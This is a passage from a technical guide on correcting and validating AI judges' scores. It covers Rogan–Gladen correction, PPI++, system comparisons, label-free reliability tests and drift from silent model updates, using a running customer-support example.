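The standard error is the square root of 0.0023, about 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 9.5 points. The usual interval around the raw score, 60% plus or minus 3 points, is much narrower and doesn't contain the corrected estimate. With 100 labels of each kind and 1,000 other replies, the corrected interval would be about plus or minus 10 points.

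The delta method's approximation can be poor when there are few labels. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary passes and fails to the counts, which gives the company an interval from 40% to 59%. They tested it on simulated judges, including one with the same error rates as the support judge, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. Across 10,000 simulations at each of 21 values of θ, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of θ.

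They also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and the calibration set was a random tenth of the human votes. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time.

An evaluator can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad replies to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten of each, estimating the error rates, and then putting more of the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. For the support judge, their rule would split 200 labels into about 107 bad replies and 93 good ones, which is barely better than an even split. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows which replies are bad until staff have labelled them.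 If the company labelled extra replies that the judge failed, it would leave out many of the bad replies that the judge passed, so its estimate of q0 would be too high unless it weighted the sample to compensate.

### Is the judge worth using?

The company could have got a more precise estimate from the staff grades alone. Staff passed 150 of the 300 randomly chosen replies they graded, which gives an estimate of 50%, plus or minus 5.7 points. Correcting the judge's score gives an interval of plus or minus 9.5 points. If the judge graded an unlimited number of replies, the corrected interval would still be plus or minus 7.3 points, because the uncertainty in q0 and q1 would remain.

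Adding 700 verdicts makes the estimate worse because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the fact, also known from the labels, that half of a random sample of replies were good.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must be above about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps when the true share of good answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On AlpacaEval, a different set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help estimate GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge saves human labels can therefore depend on the task.

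Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* for answers that are simply right or wrong. They had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels were needed to reach a given precision with the judge, and how many with a plain random sample and no judge. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none of the pairs on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

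Accuracy poorly predicted which judges reduced the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would take four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 graded about 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, correctly and reduced the labels needed by about 31%. Because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, a judge could look accurate by accepting nearly all of GPT-5.5's answers.

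These are best cases, because Choi and colleagues assume the evaluator can choose the ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label. Judges also cost money to run, so using GPT-5.5 to grade Llama would save money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09. In the least favourable of the six pairs, a label would have to cost more than $21.55.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies being measured, there are better ways to combine them with the judge's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

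θ = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies − (judge's pass rate on the labelled replies − staff's pass rate on the same replies)

For the company, this gives 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. The method doesn't require separate error rates for good and bad replies, or division by J.

A poor judge can still add noise, so a refinement called PPI++ gives its verdicts a weight, λ:

θ = staff's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

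The formula doesn't use the judge's verdicts when λ = 0, and it is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The best λ for the support judge is about 0.44. If the judge had passed 64% of the unlabelled replies instead of 60%, PPI would have raised the estimate from 50% to 54%, and PPI++ only to about 52%.

Pass/fail verdicts allow an even simpler method. Staff passed 135 of the 180 labelled replies that the judge passed, or 75%, and 15 of the 120 that it failed, or 12.5%. The company can apply those percentages to all 1,000 replies. Of the 600 that the judge passed, about 450 should be good, and of the 400 that it failed, about 50, for a total of about 500. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method and PPI++ with the best weight are equally precise in large samples, and that both are more precise than ordinary PPI and the Rogan–Gladen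 correction unless the judge is perfect.

This table shows the 95% intervals for an assistant whose replies are good half the time, graded by the support judge:

| Method | 300 labels, 700 other replies | 200 labels, 1,000 other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.5 points | ±10.3 points |
| PPI | ±6.1 points | ±6.8 points |
| Staff labels alone | ±5.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±5.7 points |

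With PPI++, the judge's verdicts do narrow the interval, to 4.9 points. The company would need about 407 staff labels to get the same interval without the judge, so using the verdicts has the same effect as adding about 107 labels.

The correction also removes much of the disagreement between judges found in the sensitivity analysis, where judges B and C passed about 49% and 69% of the current assistant's replies. If the company ran each of them on the same 1,000 replies and corrected its verdicts with the same 300 staff labels, all three judges should give an estimate of around 50%, and the estimates would differ mostly in precision. This is because PPI subtracts each judge's average error, which is negative for a strict judge and positive for a lenient one.

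Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three competitors, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per competitor, for calibration. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, against 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The intervals around the raw scores were unreliable, and they never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and competitor.

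PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, but the standard formula gives an interval only 24 to 26 points wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges probably added nothing useful here. In theory, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone, but this assumes the evaluator knows the best weight. With so few labels, estimating the weight adds uncertainty.

There is also a limit to how much any judge can save. With unlimited free verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the value of each human label by:

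1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. For the support judge, ρ² is 0.375, so it could make 300 labels worth at most 480. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024) prove that if the judge is no better at the task than the evaluated model, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This is a serious limit for anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

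For subjective work, the savings can be much smaller. After Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges' scores, the average bias mostly disappeared, but the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such scores would add only as much precision as about 9% more labels. Lyu and Thompson found small gains in precision at best. Each response had only one rating, so part of the unexplained variation is disagreement among workers, but that disagreement still limits the savings.

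For marks on a scale from 1 to 5, the Rogan–Gladen method replaces q0 and q1 with a table of 25 rates, showing how often replies that deserve a given mark receive each of the five marks from the judge. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this correction with simulated grades on a six-level scale. The judge put about 312 of 1,000 items in the "weak accept" category when the correct number was 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Each level needs enough labels of its own, so they suggest merging levels that the judge rarely uses. PPI is easier to extend to scales, because it can correct an average mark without such a table.

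### When the replies change

So far, the staff labels and the judge's verdicts have come from the same month. Labels are expensive, so the company may want to use March's labels to correct the judge's score for June. Whether that works depends on what has changed, and each method relies on something different staying the same:

- Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge still passes the same share of good replies and fails the same share of bad ones.
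- PPI assumes that the judge's average error is unchanged.
- The method based on 75% and 12.5% assumes that those are still the shares of good replies among the judge's passes and fails.

Suppose that by June the assistant has improved and 80% of its replies are good, while the judge's error rates are unchanged. The judge will pass 78% of the replies. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 80%, which is correct. PPI subtracts the old error of 10 points and gives 68%. The third method is even further off, because a larger share of the replies the judge passes are now good.

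Now suppose that half of June's replies are good, as in March, but that the bad ones have become harder to spot. In March, a fifth of the bad replies were subtle. If half of them are subtle in June, q0 falls from 70% to 55%, and the judge passes 67.5% of all replies. Rogan–Gladen has the largest error in this case:

| Change since March | True share | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | Shares by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
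| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More good replies | 80% | 80% | 68% | 61% |
| Subtler bad replies | 50% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 55% |

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it can correct for judge errors even when the share of good answers differs between the calibration and test data. In their simulations, the true share was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, and Rogan–Gladen was the only method that remained unbiased throughout. But the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets. They acknowledge that error rates may differ between the sets if the length or style of the answers changes, and suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers.

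An impossible result can be a sign that the error rates no longer apply. Rogan–Gladen gives a figure above 100% whenever the judge's pass rate is higher than q1. If the support judge passed 93% of June's replies, the corrected share would be 105%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of judges under different conditions, the correction pushed 30 of 35 accuracy figures above 100%, and for 28 of them the entire 95% interval was above 100%. Chance variation in the calibration sample can't easily explain so many. Lee and colleagues' code rounds such values down to 100%, so it's worth checking the unrounded result first.

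A plausible result doesn't prove that the old rates still apply. If the company can afford to label a fresh random sample in June, it can use PPI++, which doesn't assume that June is like March.

### Comparing two systems

Companies often care more about whether a new assistant is better than about its exact score. If the judge's error rates are the same for both assistants, the company only has to divide the difference in raw scores by J:

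difference in θ = difference in raw scores / J

In the sensitivity analysis, judge A passed 60% of the current assistant's replies and 54% of last year's. With J = 0.6, the 6-point lead becomes a 10-point lead.

The correction can mislead when the judge finds one system's mistakes harder to spot than another's. Suppose the company builds system B to succeed its current assistant, system A, and exactly half of each system's replies are good. B's bad replies are more fluent, so the judge catches only 60% of them, compared with 70% of A's. It passes 65% of B's replies and 60% of A's. If the company uses A's error rates to correct both scores, B's becomes (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 58%, and A's becomes 50%. The correction has increased B's false lead from 5 points to 8. Labelling more of A's replies would make the company more confident in that lead without reducing it.

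Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that comes from sharing a calibration in this way. If the labels come from system A, the error in B's corrected score is:

error = [θ × (q1 for B − q1 for A) − (1 − θ) × (q0 for B − q0 for A)] / J for A

Here θ is B's true share of good replies. In the example, the error is −0.5 × (−0.1) / 0.6, or about 8 points. With a J of 0.2, the same 10-point gap in q0 would produce an error of 25 points.

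In Fiedler's simulations, one system was truly 5 points better than the other. When J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the raw scores did, and its intervals missed the true difference more often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system stayed fairly close to the truth throughout.

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on subjects from MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, the true difference was known. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's answers only, as a company might with an older system that it had already labelled. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

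| Method | Biology | Mathematics | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 | +9.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 | +20.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 | −7.3 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 | +4.4 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was really 5 points ahead. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result. A different judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with an estimate of −22 points. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval, from 6 to 24 points, just missed the true value.

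The judge's quality explains most of this. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's good reasoning from its bad. Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluators publish J for each system and the difference between the two values, each with an interval. In biology, the interval for the difference was far from zero, which would have given an evaluator reason not to use one calibration for both systems.

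But a shared correction can distort the comparison even when the systems show no clear difference in J. In engineering, the interval for that difference included zero, yet the correction turned a lead of 1 point into one of 21. Mistral Large was more lenient with Gemma than with Qwen, passing 5.5 percentage points more of its good answers and failing 15.9 points fewer of its bad ones. These two differences partly cancel out in J, but both raise Gemma's score. If they had been equal in size, J would have been the same for both models and the comparison would still have been badly wrong. Evaluators should therefore publish q1 and q0 for each system as well as J.

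Raw scores can also put systems in the wrong order even when the judge makes few mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can bias a system's score by 5 points in either direction, and the direction can differ between systems. Without further information, raw scores are certain to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points. Systems that are better than the judge are most at risk. If the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a system loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong.

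Correction doesn't always improve a ranking. In Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment, Gemini 3 Flash's raw scores never ranked all six models correctly, while the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the reduction in bias. When the calibration set was 40% of the votes instead of 10%, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

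The safest design for the support company is to have staff label a random sample of replies from each assistant, ideally to the same customer questions, and to apply PPI++ to each assistant separately. If each assistant has 300 labelled replies and 700 unlabelled ones, the interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 7 points. Using the same questions should narrow the interval somewhat, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. Fiedler recommends calculating the interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each resample should keep the two assistants' replies to the same question together.

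### What to publish

The company should publish the corrected figure, the raw one, and enough information for readers to see how it got from one to the other. This information includes the calibration evidence in the provenance record, the name of the correction method, and whether the labels came from the system being measured. The company should also explain what the interval covers. The intervals in this section account for chance in which replies and labels were chosen, but not for mistakes by staff.

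If J is low, or the judge's error rates differ a lot between systems, the company should make a weaker claim. Fiedler warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result, so the company should settle on a method before it sees the scores.

For the support assistant, the published result could read:

> We estimate that 50% of our assistant's English-language replies in March 2026 were helpful (95% interval: 45% to 55%). We used PPI++ to combine staff labels for 300 randomly chosen replies with an AI judge's verdicts on those replies and 700 others. The judge's uncorrected pass rate was 60%. It passed 90% of the replies that staff passed (95% interval: 84% to 94%) and failed 70% of those that staff failed (62% to 77%), which gives a Youden's J of 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69).

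## Which faults can be found without human labels?

The company's corrected estimate of 50% depends on 300 labels from staff, and the company will need new labels when the judge or the replies change. Some faults can be found without labels, because the company can build test cases whose right answer follows from how it made them. If it shows a judge two copies of one reply and asks which is better, the only right answer is a tie. Swapping the order of two different replies shouldn't change the winner. Deleting the next step that the rubric requires should lower a reply's score, and rewording the reply without changing its meaning should leave the score the same.

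The first two tests are for judges that compare replies. The support judge marks one reply at a time, so the nearest equivalent is to submit the same reply twice and see whether the verdict changes. In the provenance record, it changed for 12 of 200 replies.

### Two copies of the same answer

Usami and colleagues measure how often a judge states a preference when there is nothing to prefer. They call this rate dark current, after the small current a light detector produces in complete darkness. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, they tested three open-weight judges this way, with 120 calls each. Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B never stated a preference, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 80 times (67%).

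The revised paper breaks the 67% down by type of answer. In 40 of the 120 calls both answers were empty, in 40 they contained only spaces, and in 40 they were two copies of the same real text. Llama stated a preference in all 80 calls with blank answers and in none of the 40 with real text, so the 67% was an average of 100% and 0%. If only 10 of the 120 calls had used blank answers, the same judge would have scored 8%.

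The first version also gave a 95% interval of 58% to 74%, which assumed that the 120 calls were independent. But the calls with empty answers all used one prompt and the calls with spaces all used another, so the 80 failures were two observations repeated many times. The revision drops the claim that these rates generalise. A company that runs this test should report each kind of input separately and count distinct test cases instead of calls. The blank inputs matter more if the company's assistant often returns nothing.

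### The same content in different words

Llama's clean result on real duplicates didn't last once the wording differed. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Since the two answers were equally good by the study's definition, the judge should have called every pair a tie. When it didn't, there were three possibilities:

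- **Stable content preference:** it chose the same answer in both orders.
- **Position preference:** it chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different answer each time.
- **One-sided verdict:** it chose an answer in one order and called a tie in the other.

Qwen 2.5 14B had 27 pairs of the first kind, 32 of the second and 1 of the third. The first two kinds each produce two false preferences and a one-sided verdict produces one, so the total is 27 × 2 + 32 × 2 + 1 = 119 out of 120 verdicts, or 99%. These are the counts for all three judges:

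| Result for each pair | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Same position in both orders | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Preference in one order only | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Tie in both orders | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| False preferences, as a share of 120 verdicts | 100% | 99% | 26% |

The first two judges have almost the same overall rate but need different remedies. Showing every pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie resolves 58 of Llama's 60 pairs, but only 32 of Qwen 14B's, because in another 27 Qwen picks the same wording in both orders. Those 27 may not be mistakes. If the support company's definition of helpfulness includes clarity, a judge can reasonably prefer the clearer of two replies with the same content.

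### Swapping the order

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for position bias, the gap between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most affected by order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the least affected, with biases of 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points. Stronger models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 8 points. Models from the same family can also differ widely, as the two Gemini 2.5 models did.

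The order of answers can affect a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is zero. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, and picks whichever answer comes first for 10 of them and whichever comes second for another 10. The two tendencies cancel out, so the bias is zero, but swapping the answers changes the winner in a fifth of the pairs. The flip rate measures this share.

Norman and colleagues measured the flip rate for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder items. Evaluators should therefore swap the order of answers in pairs that are about as hard as those the judge will grade. They should also rerun some pairs in the same order, since some verdicts would change even without a swap.

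### Removing a requirement

A judge that called every comparison a tie would pass all of these tests, so an evaluator also needs cases in which the verdict should change. For each of ten tasks with five requirements, Usami and colleagues wrote a series of answers, each meeting all the requirements that the previous one met, plus one more. In any pair from the same series, the judge should have preferred the later answer.

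When the answers were one requirement apart, Qwen 2.5 32B chose the better one 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 61%. Llama needed a gap of four requirements to reach 75%. With a gap of five, every judge was right every time, but the better answer in those pairs was also four words shorter in every task, so a judge that preferred short answers would also have scored 100%.

Next, they told Qwen 32B to call a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording or style. Its false preferences between equally good answers fell from 26% to zero. But its success rate when one answer lacked a requirement also fell, from 94% to 50%, and all the verdicts it lost became ties. The first version of the paper concluded that such a prompt changes the judge's threshold for declaring a winner without reducing its ability to tell answers apart, but the revised version withdraws that conclusion. For the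 support company, a prompt written to stop the judge from rewarding style could also stop it from detecting a missing next step.

### Realistic questions and overall passes

The main study in the revised paper used 102 questions, 17 from each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies better and worse answers. The two answers in each pair had similar lengths. The study ran two judges, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with a neutral prompt and with a strict one that asked for a winner only if one answer had a material advantage. In each of these four conditions, the judge compared two copies of the better answer, then compared the better answer with the worse one in both orders. Usami and colleagues fixed the questions, settings and analysis before running either judge.

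In all four conditions, the judge showed no preference between the copies in any of the 102 cases. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.9%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false preferences in 102 tries, so 2.9% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. (After n tries with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.)

Usami and colleagues also required the judges to be useful, which meant choosing the better answer at a rate reliably above 75%. Neither judge met this threshold with the strict prompt. A report that covered only the duplicates would have shown four perfect results, including the two from the strict prompt.

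They later ran Qwen 3.8 and gpt-oss on the same questions. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. This raised the upper bound on that rate to about 6%, too high for gpt-oss to pass. With about 100 cases, one or two verdicts can decide whether a model passes.

A larger extension used 485 questions and one judge, which passed overall with both prompts. But on the subset that tests precise instruction-following, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) with the strict prompt. An overall figure can easily hide a result like this. If a sixth of the support company's questions were about warranties, a judge could grade 38% of the warranty replies and 85% of the others correctly, and still be correct on about 77% of the total.

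Another judge, a small Devstral model, produced no result because the parser rejected 211 of its 612 verdicts, which the model had wrapped in formatting marks. The parser rejected 188 of 306 verdicts with the neutral prompt and 23 of 306 with the strict one. The change in wording largely fixed the problem, even though it had nothing to do with the output format.

Usami and colleagues also used short programs, for which exhaustive testing can settle whether two answers are equivalent. On a set of 96 coding tasks, all three judges passed. On a subset of 32, the prompt then included a third program and told the judge to ignore it. This made no difference to gpt-oss. With the neutral prompt, Qwen 3.8 changed its verdict on 7 of the 32 pairs of equivalent programs, and its rate of correct ties fell from 100% to 86%. When one program was better, the extra program raised Qwen's success rate from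 92% to 98%. Material that a judge is told to ignore can therefore make its verdicts more or less accurate.

### Item response models

Examiners use item response models to estimate both pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from one set of test results. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies one of these, the graded response model, to judges that give marks. Each judge marks the same answers using four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms.

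The model assumes that each answer has a single quality, θ, whichever version of the prompt the judge used. It then estimates how each version turns that quality into a mark:

P(mark is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of getting a mark of k or higher, and α is how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α is 2 and β₄ is 0.5, an answer with a quality (θ) of 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If the typos raised β₄ to 1, the chance would fall to 50%. The answer is the same, so the model treats the drop as an effect of the prompt. But θ is estimated from the judge's own marks, so it may not match how people would rate the answer's quality.

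To measure consistency, the study groups answers by the mark they received, calculates how much θ varies within each group, and averages the result over the groups. It does this for each of the four versions of the prompt, then divides the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. If the averages were 0.20, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20, the result would be about 0.04. If the last average were 0.30 instead, the result would be about 0.2. The study accepts results up to 0.10. It also requires a reliability coefficient (the share of variation that isn't measurement error) of at least 0.7.

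Seven models graded summaries, conversations, general answers and images on 20 criteria, and none met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries, but its consistency score on the fourth, coherence, was 0.29. For images, no judge was consistent on any criterion. Consistency scores ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although the reliability coefficients were all at least 0.80. A judge can therefore separate good images from bad ones quite precisely with one prompt and still be sensitive to small changes in that prompt.

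More detailed instructions and a request for step-by-step reasoning often helped. For the naturalness of conversations, they improved GPT-4o's consistency score from 0.28 to 0.01 (lower is better). But they worsened GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.11 to 0.47, so an evaluator can't rely on these changes without testing them.

The consistency score also does not detect a shift that affects every answer equally. Suppose the typos made a judge take one mark off every answer. Answers that used to get 4 would all get 3, but they would still be grouped together, with the same variation within each group. The judge would look perfectly consistent even though an assistant's pass rate had fallen sharply. The β values or a comparison of average marks would show the change, so an evaluator should check one of those too.

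An evaluator who has marks from several judges but no human ratings can also fit the related model that Cong and colleagues used. The model will show which judges are stricter than the rest and which answers get erratic marks, but it can't reveal a fault that all the judges share.

### A ready-made set of tests

Evaluators can use software to generate test cases instead of writing them all by hand. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for this from RAND, a US research organisation. One model alters existing answers, another checks the alterations, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The tool can reformat, paraphrase, lengthen or shorten an answer, or rewrite it so that it deserves the opposite verdict.

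They tried it on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, ask whether an answer is harmful or unsafe, and PERSUADE asks for marks from 1 to 6 for school essays. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict or mark, averaged over the four:

| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
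|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 35% to 53% | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

The top row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. The judges gave unchanged essays the expected mark only 38% of the time, so scores of 35% to 53% after a layout change aren't evidence of harm. Layout changes did lower the scores on HarmBench, by 6 to 18 points, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered them more than layout changes did. Each test also used only about ten answers, so even a judge that got ten out of ten could have a true failure rate as high as 26%.

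The bottom row is more worrying because it suggests that judges often miss a change that should reverse their verdict. A larger study should check the exact figures before anyone relies on them.

In a fourth test, the software edited 16 transcripts of AI agents at work so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which stood in for Sonnet, caught 11 of the violations, and the other three judges caught 14. But people first had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. A test that needs no human labels may still need people to check that the test cases are as intended.

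### How a bad judge can pass

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe the extreme case of a judge that always returns the same verdict. It gets a perfect score for stability because no harmless edit changes its verdict. They propose reporting how often the verdict stays the same after a harmless edit together with how often it changes after an edit that alters the meaning. They prove that a judge can have any combination of these two rates, so a high score on the first is no evidence about the second.

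Seven judges graded whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, both before and after edits. Three people checked every edit. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the edits that altered the meaning, changing its verdict after 56% of them, while Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after 9%.

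The judges detected 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, but only 26% of those that made it more certain. When the edit removed a hedge, they detected it only 21% of the time. The support company should worry about this kind of edit, because deleting "usually" from "Refunds usually arrive within five days" turns a description into a promise that the company may not be able to keep.

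The human checks also showed that some edits meant to be harmless changed the meaning. The model that generated them had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. For 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, a majority of the checkers thought the meaning had changed. Without those checks, the study would have penalised judges for noticing a real difference. A filter for such phrases brought the figure down to 11%, but the checkers still disagreed about some of the padding, so Chen and colleagues left it out of the results.

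Even a judge that does well on both rates can reward the wrong quality. For example, a support judge might check only whether a reply mentions a deadline and includes a link. It would give identical replies the same verdict, ignore harmless rewording, and fail any reply with the next step deleted. But it would also pass a reply that gives customers 60 days to return a parcel when the policy allows 30. A test with altered deadlines would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to write it.

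These tests also can't measure the error rates the company needs to correct its 60%. If the judge fails 95 of 100 replies from which staff have deleted the next step, that doesn't mean its q0 is 95%, because the assistant's own mistakes may be much harder to spot. The company would still need staff to label a random sample of real replies.

Agreement with human labels has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that used only surface features of answers, such as length and formatting. These programs predicted 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without checking whether the answers were true, and a test with altered facts would reveal this fault.

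### A short battery, in order of cost

The support company already has the judge's verdicts on its 1,000 replies, so most of these tests need only one extra call per case. If it tested 100 cases and found no failures, it could rule out a failure rate above about 3%.

| Test | Right result | Extra calls | Staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable verdicts | None | 0 | None |
| Submit blank and off-topic replies | All fail | 20 | A few minutes |
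| Submit the same reply again | Same verdict | 100 | None |
| Change the layout with a program | Same verdict | 100 | None |
| When comparing assistants: swap the order | Same winner | 100 | None |
| When comparing assistants: show two copies | Tie | 100 | None |
| Reword passing and failing replies | Same verdict | 100 | Check that the meaning is unchanged |
| Delete the next step from passing replies | Fail | 100 | Check that no other next step remains |
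| Change a fact in passing replies, such as a deadline | Fail | 100 | Write and check every change |

All 720 calls would cost about $3 at the price Sunkavalli paid for essay marking, so staff time is the main expense. If the judge gave marks instead of passes and fails, the company could add an item response model, which would need several versions of the prompt and someone who can fit it.

The third test gives a baseline for the other tests in which the verdict should stay the same. If 6% of verdicts change when nothing else does, a change in 7% of verdicts after rewording is not concerning, but a change in 20% would be. For the last two tests, the company should report results separately for each kind of error, since a judge may catch every missing link and still overlook wrong deadlines.

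It makes sense to run the tests in this order and stop at the first serious failure, so that the company can correct the prompt before it pays staff to write the harder cases. It then has to rerun the tests from the start, because changing the prompt creates a new judge configuration.

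## How is a judge kept reliable once it is in routine use?

The support company's tests and staff labels describe one judge configuration in the spring of 2026. Suppose the company now grades 1,000 replies a month and plots the pass rate on a chart. The company controls the prompt, the rubric and the parser, but it rents the model from a provider that can change or withdraw it.

### Why a judge can change while its name stays the same

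A model name is often an alias that the provider points to newer versions as they come out. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) followed one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in 19 months. A company that used this alias for its judge throughout would have charted scores from ten different judges under one name. Google and Anthropic also state that their aliases move to newer versions.

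The usual protection is to request a fixed version of the model, which engineers call pinning. All nine developers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented one that customers could pin. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one tested in the developer's published evaluations.

Pinning a model version doesn't freeze the software and hardware that run it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times over two months. Each answer came with a code that is supposed to identify the setup that produced it. Each of the four pinned versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

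A new code doesn't necessarily mean different answers, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked behaviour instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though they had set their detector to ignore small shifts. A company can therefore rely on an open-weight judge to stay the same only if it runs its own copy or trusts the host.

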